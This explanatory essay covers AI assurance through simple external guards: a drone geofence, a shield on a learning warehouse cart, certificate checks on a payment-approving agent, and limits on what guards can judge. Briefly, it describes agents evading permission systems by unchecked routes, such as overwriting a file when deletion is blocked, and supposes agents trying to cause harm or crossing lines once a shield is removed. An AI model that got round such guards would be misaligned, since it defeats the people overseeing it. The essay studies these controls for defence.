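*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this thinking to AI. Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand almost everything that a critical component might do. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would put little trust in the learned parts of a system and much more in simpler guards around them. In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has shifted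 from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they think it should have moved the other way.

One of their examples is a geofence, a boundary that a vehicle must not cross, enforced by a guard that overrides the main controller. Suppose a drone's learned pilot would cross the boundary on one flight in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard is perfect. If the pilot isn't looking for faults in the guard, the drone crosses on at most one flight in 100,000. Now suppose the pilot and the guard share a satellite receiver, and errors in its readings take the drone over the boundary on one flight in 50,000. The bound rises to about three in 100,000, and most of the risk now comes from the receiver.

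Many guards are harder to keep simple. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guards exist and look for ways to place less trust in their learned parts. But there is little reason to believe that a guard is perfect if it relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians. If it misses pedestrians on the same dark streets as the network driving the car, the developer is left with two ordinary channels that fail together.

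### Shielding an agent while it learns

Runtime shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018, can guard a reinforcement learning agent even during training. Engineers write a safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings, and a program works out which actions could ever lead to a violation. The resulting shield blocks those actions or replaces them with safe ones, and the agent chooses freely among the rest.

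For example, imagine a warehouse cart that must not cross a painted line. Each second it can speed up by 1 metre per second, slow down by 1, or keep its speed, and it then travels at the new speed for that second. If it travels at speed *v* and brakes every second after that, it covers

*v* + (*v* − 1) + … + 1 = *v*(*v* + 1)/2 metres.

The shield therefore allows a new speed *v* only if the line is at least *v*(*v* + 1)/2 metres away.

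Suppose the cart is 5 metres from the line and moving at 2 metres per second. If it sped up to 3, it would need 6 metres to stop, so the shield blocks that move. Keeping its speed at 2 requires only 3 metres, so the shield allows it. A check that looked only one second ahead would have let the cart speed up, because it would still be 2 metres short of the line after that second. But even with full braking from then on, it would cross the line two seconds later.

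The shield also always has a safe move to allow. After an allowed move at speed *v*, at least *v*(*v* − 1)/2 metres remain, which is exactly the distance the cart needs to stop if it slows to *v* − 1 on the next move. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds for an untrained agent and even for one that was rewarded in training for crossing the line.

The proof depends on the brakes, so it no longer applies on a wet floor where the cart needs two seconds to lose 1 metre per second. Working out which actions are safe can also become impractical. One cart with 100 positions and four speeds has 400 possible states, but ten such carts have about 10²⁶ joint states, too many to check one by one. The shield also doesn't change the agent's goals, so if somebody removes it, an agent that has learned to keep trying actions the shield blocks may cross the line.

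### Certificates for agents that use tools

Work published in 2026 applies the same idea to language-model agents that call other programs and act on the results. A small program allows or blocks each action the model proposes.

Two errors can each be harmless alone but dangerous together, as they were for the crane with a faulty scale and a mistaken weather report. *CAGE* proves that separate certificates can miss such cases. In its example, an agent is about to approve a payment. The record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, for which the limit is 0.60. But the source label could be out of date, and the score may come from a sanctions check, for which the limit is 0.52. The true score could also be up to 0.10 higher than recorded.

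| What may be wrong | Highest possible score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Only the source | 0.46 | 0.52 | Safe |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Unsafe |

The first two checks are both correct, but a system that required both to pass would still approve the payment. With these limits, any recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 has the same problem. *CAGE* instead tries each plausible source with the highest plausible score and sends the decision to a person if any combination is unsafe.

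This closes the gap only for errors within the stated allowances. In its experiments, *CAGE* sets the allowance for numerical errors to cover 95% of the errors observed in the tested faults, so some errors exceed it. It normally allows for one wrong label, but recommends allowing for two against an attacker who can cause such faults. When nobody has written the approval policy as a program, *CAGE* trains a network to imitate it. The certificate then covers the network's decisions, which may differ from the policy.

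Some certificates do combine. Koomullil gives each stage of a pipeline a certificate with two numbers: how large a change in its input it can tolerate (*m*), and how much it can magnify a change before passing it on (*g*). The whole pipeline can then tolerate an initial change of up to the smallest value of

*m*ᵢ / (*g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the first stage tolerates changes of up to 0.3 and at most doubles them, while the second tolerates changes of up to 0.1. The pipeline tolerates changes of up to 0.05, since a larger one might exceed 0.1 by the time it reaches the second stage. We can work this out because the first certificate limits how much the first stage can enlarge a change. In the payment example, neither certificate covers how a change of source affects the margin for error in the score.

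Even a certificate that covers every combination of errors helps only if the agent has to go through the program that checks it. *CAGE* cites a stress test of existing permission systems in which an agent could make the same change by a route the system did not check. For example, if a guard blocks the command for deleting a file, an agent may still be able to overwrite the file with an empty one.

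Koomullil's guard for file operations missed a third of the unsafe actions in its test, so it is not a possibly perfect channel. Because it is known to be imperfect, *p*_B is 1 and the product reduces to *p*_A. The guard is still useful, but the developer has to justify its value by testing, as with any other layer. The developer could tell from its log which conditions to extend. Claiming perfection for an improved version would require new evidence.

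A narrower property is easier to verify. Eslamimehr used a model checker, a program that examines the possible states of a simplified design, to verify a separation of powers in SAGE, a proposed control system. Under this separation, the AI classifiers that judge whether content is dangerous cannot give themselves the authority to take exceptional measures, such as passing information to outsiders. The classifiers can still misjudge content, but the separation limits how much damage a wrong judgement can do.

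### When recognising harm takes as much skill as the task

The case for a simple guard is strongest when harm is easy to describe, such as a cart crossing a line. Harm is much harder to define in a legal brief or a research plan, and a program that could judge it might need to understand the subject as well as the system it guards does.

Koomullil sets a similar limit on what his programs are meant to prove. They can prove that the retrieved evidence supports, say, exactly 82.3% of the claims in an answer, weighted by importance, but they are not meant to prove that a legal brief is sound. In one test on a public set of questions, his method caught every contradiction he had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler check based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. He revised the test and its hypotheses more than once before getting these results, so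 someone else needs to repeat them.

More importantly, a learned model decides whether a passage contradicts a claim. The proof covers the arithmetic done with the model's judgements, but the judgements themselves, which require understanding, remain unverified. Koomullil says the framework is not meant for creative writing or open-ended generation.

A simple guard on an agent that plans chemistry experiments can check each plan against a spending limit and a list of banned substances. It can't tell whether a new mixture of permitted substances will explode, because predicting this may take as much knowledge of chemistry as designing the experiment. A guard that could predict this would probably be another large model, trained on many of the same papers as the agent. Nobody could call that guard possibly perfect, and it might well overlook the same reactions as the agent.

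The laboratory could instead limit each experiment to one gram and run it in a chamber built to withstand the most powerful explosion that a gram of any chemical could cause. The guard then only has to measure mass, not predict the reaction. This works even if the agent is trying to cause an explosion, provided that the agent cannot disable the scales or combine several samples. However, the laboratory can't run experiments that need more than a gram.

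This solution works when damage depends on something people can measure and cap, such as mass, speed or money. It doesn't work if the agent designs viruses, since a tiny sample could start a pandemic, or if it advises a government, since a few misleading sentences could contribute to a war. A guard could still prevent such an agent from synthesising DNA or sending messages on its own. But before people act on the agent's designs or advice, someone has to judge whether these are safe, and no simple verified program can do that.
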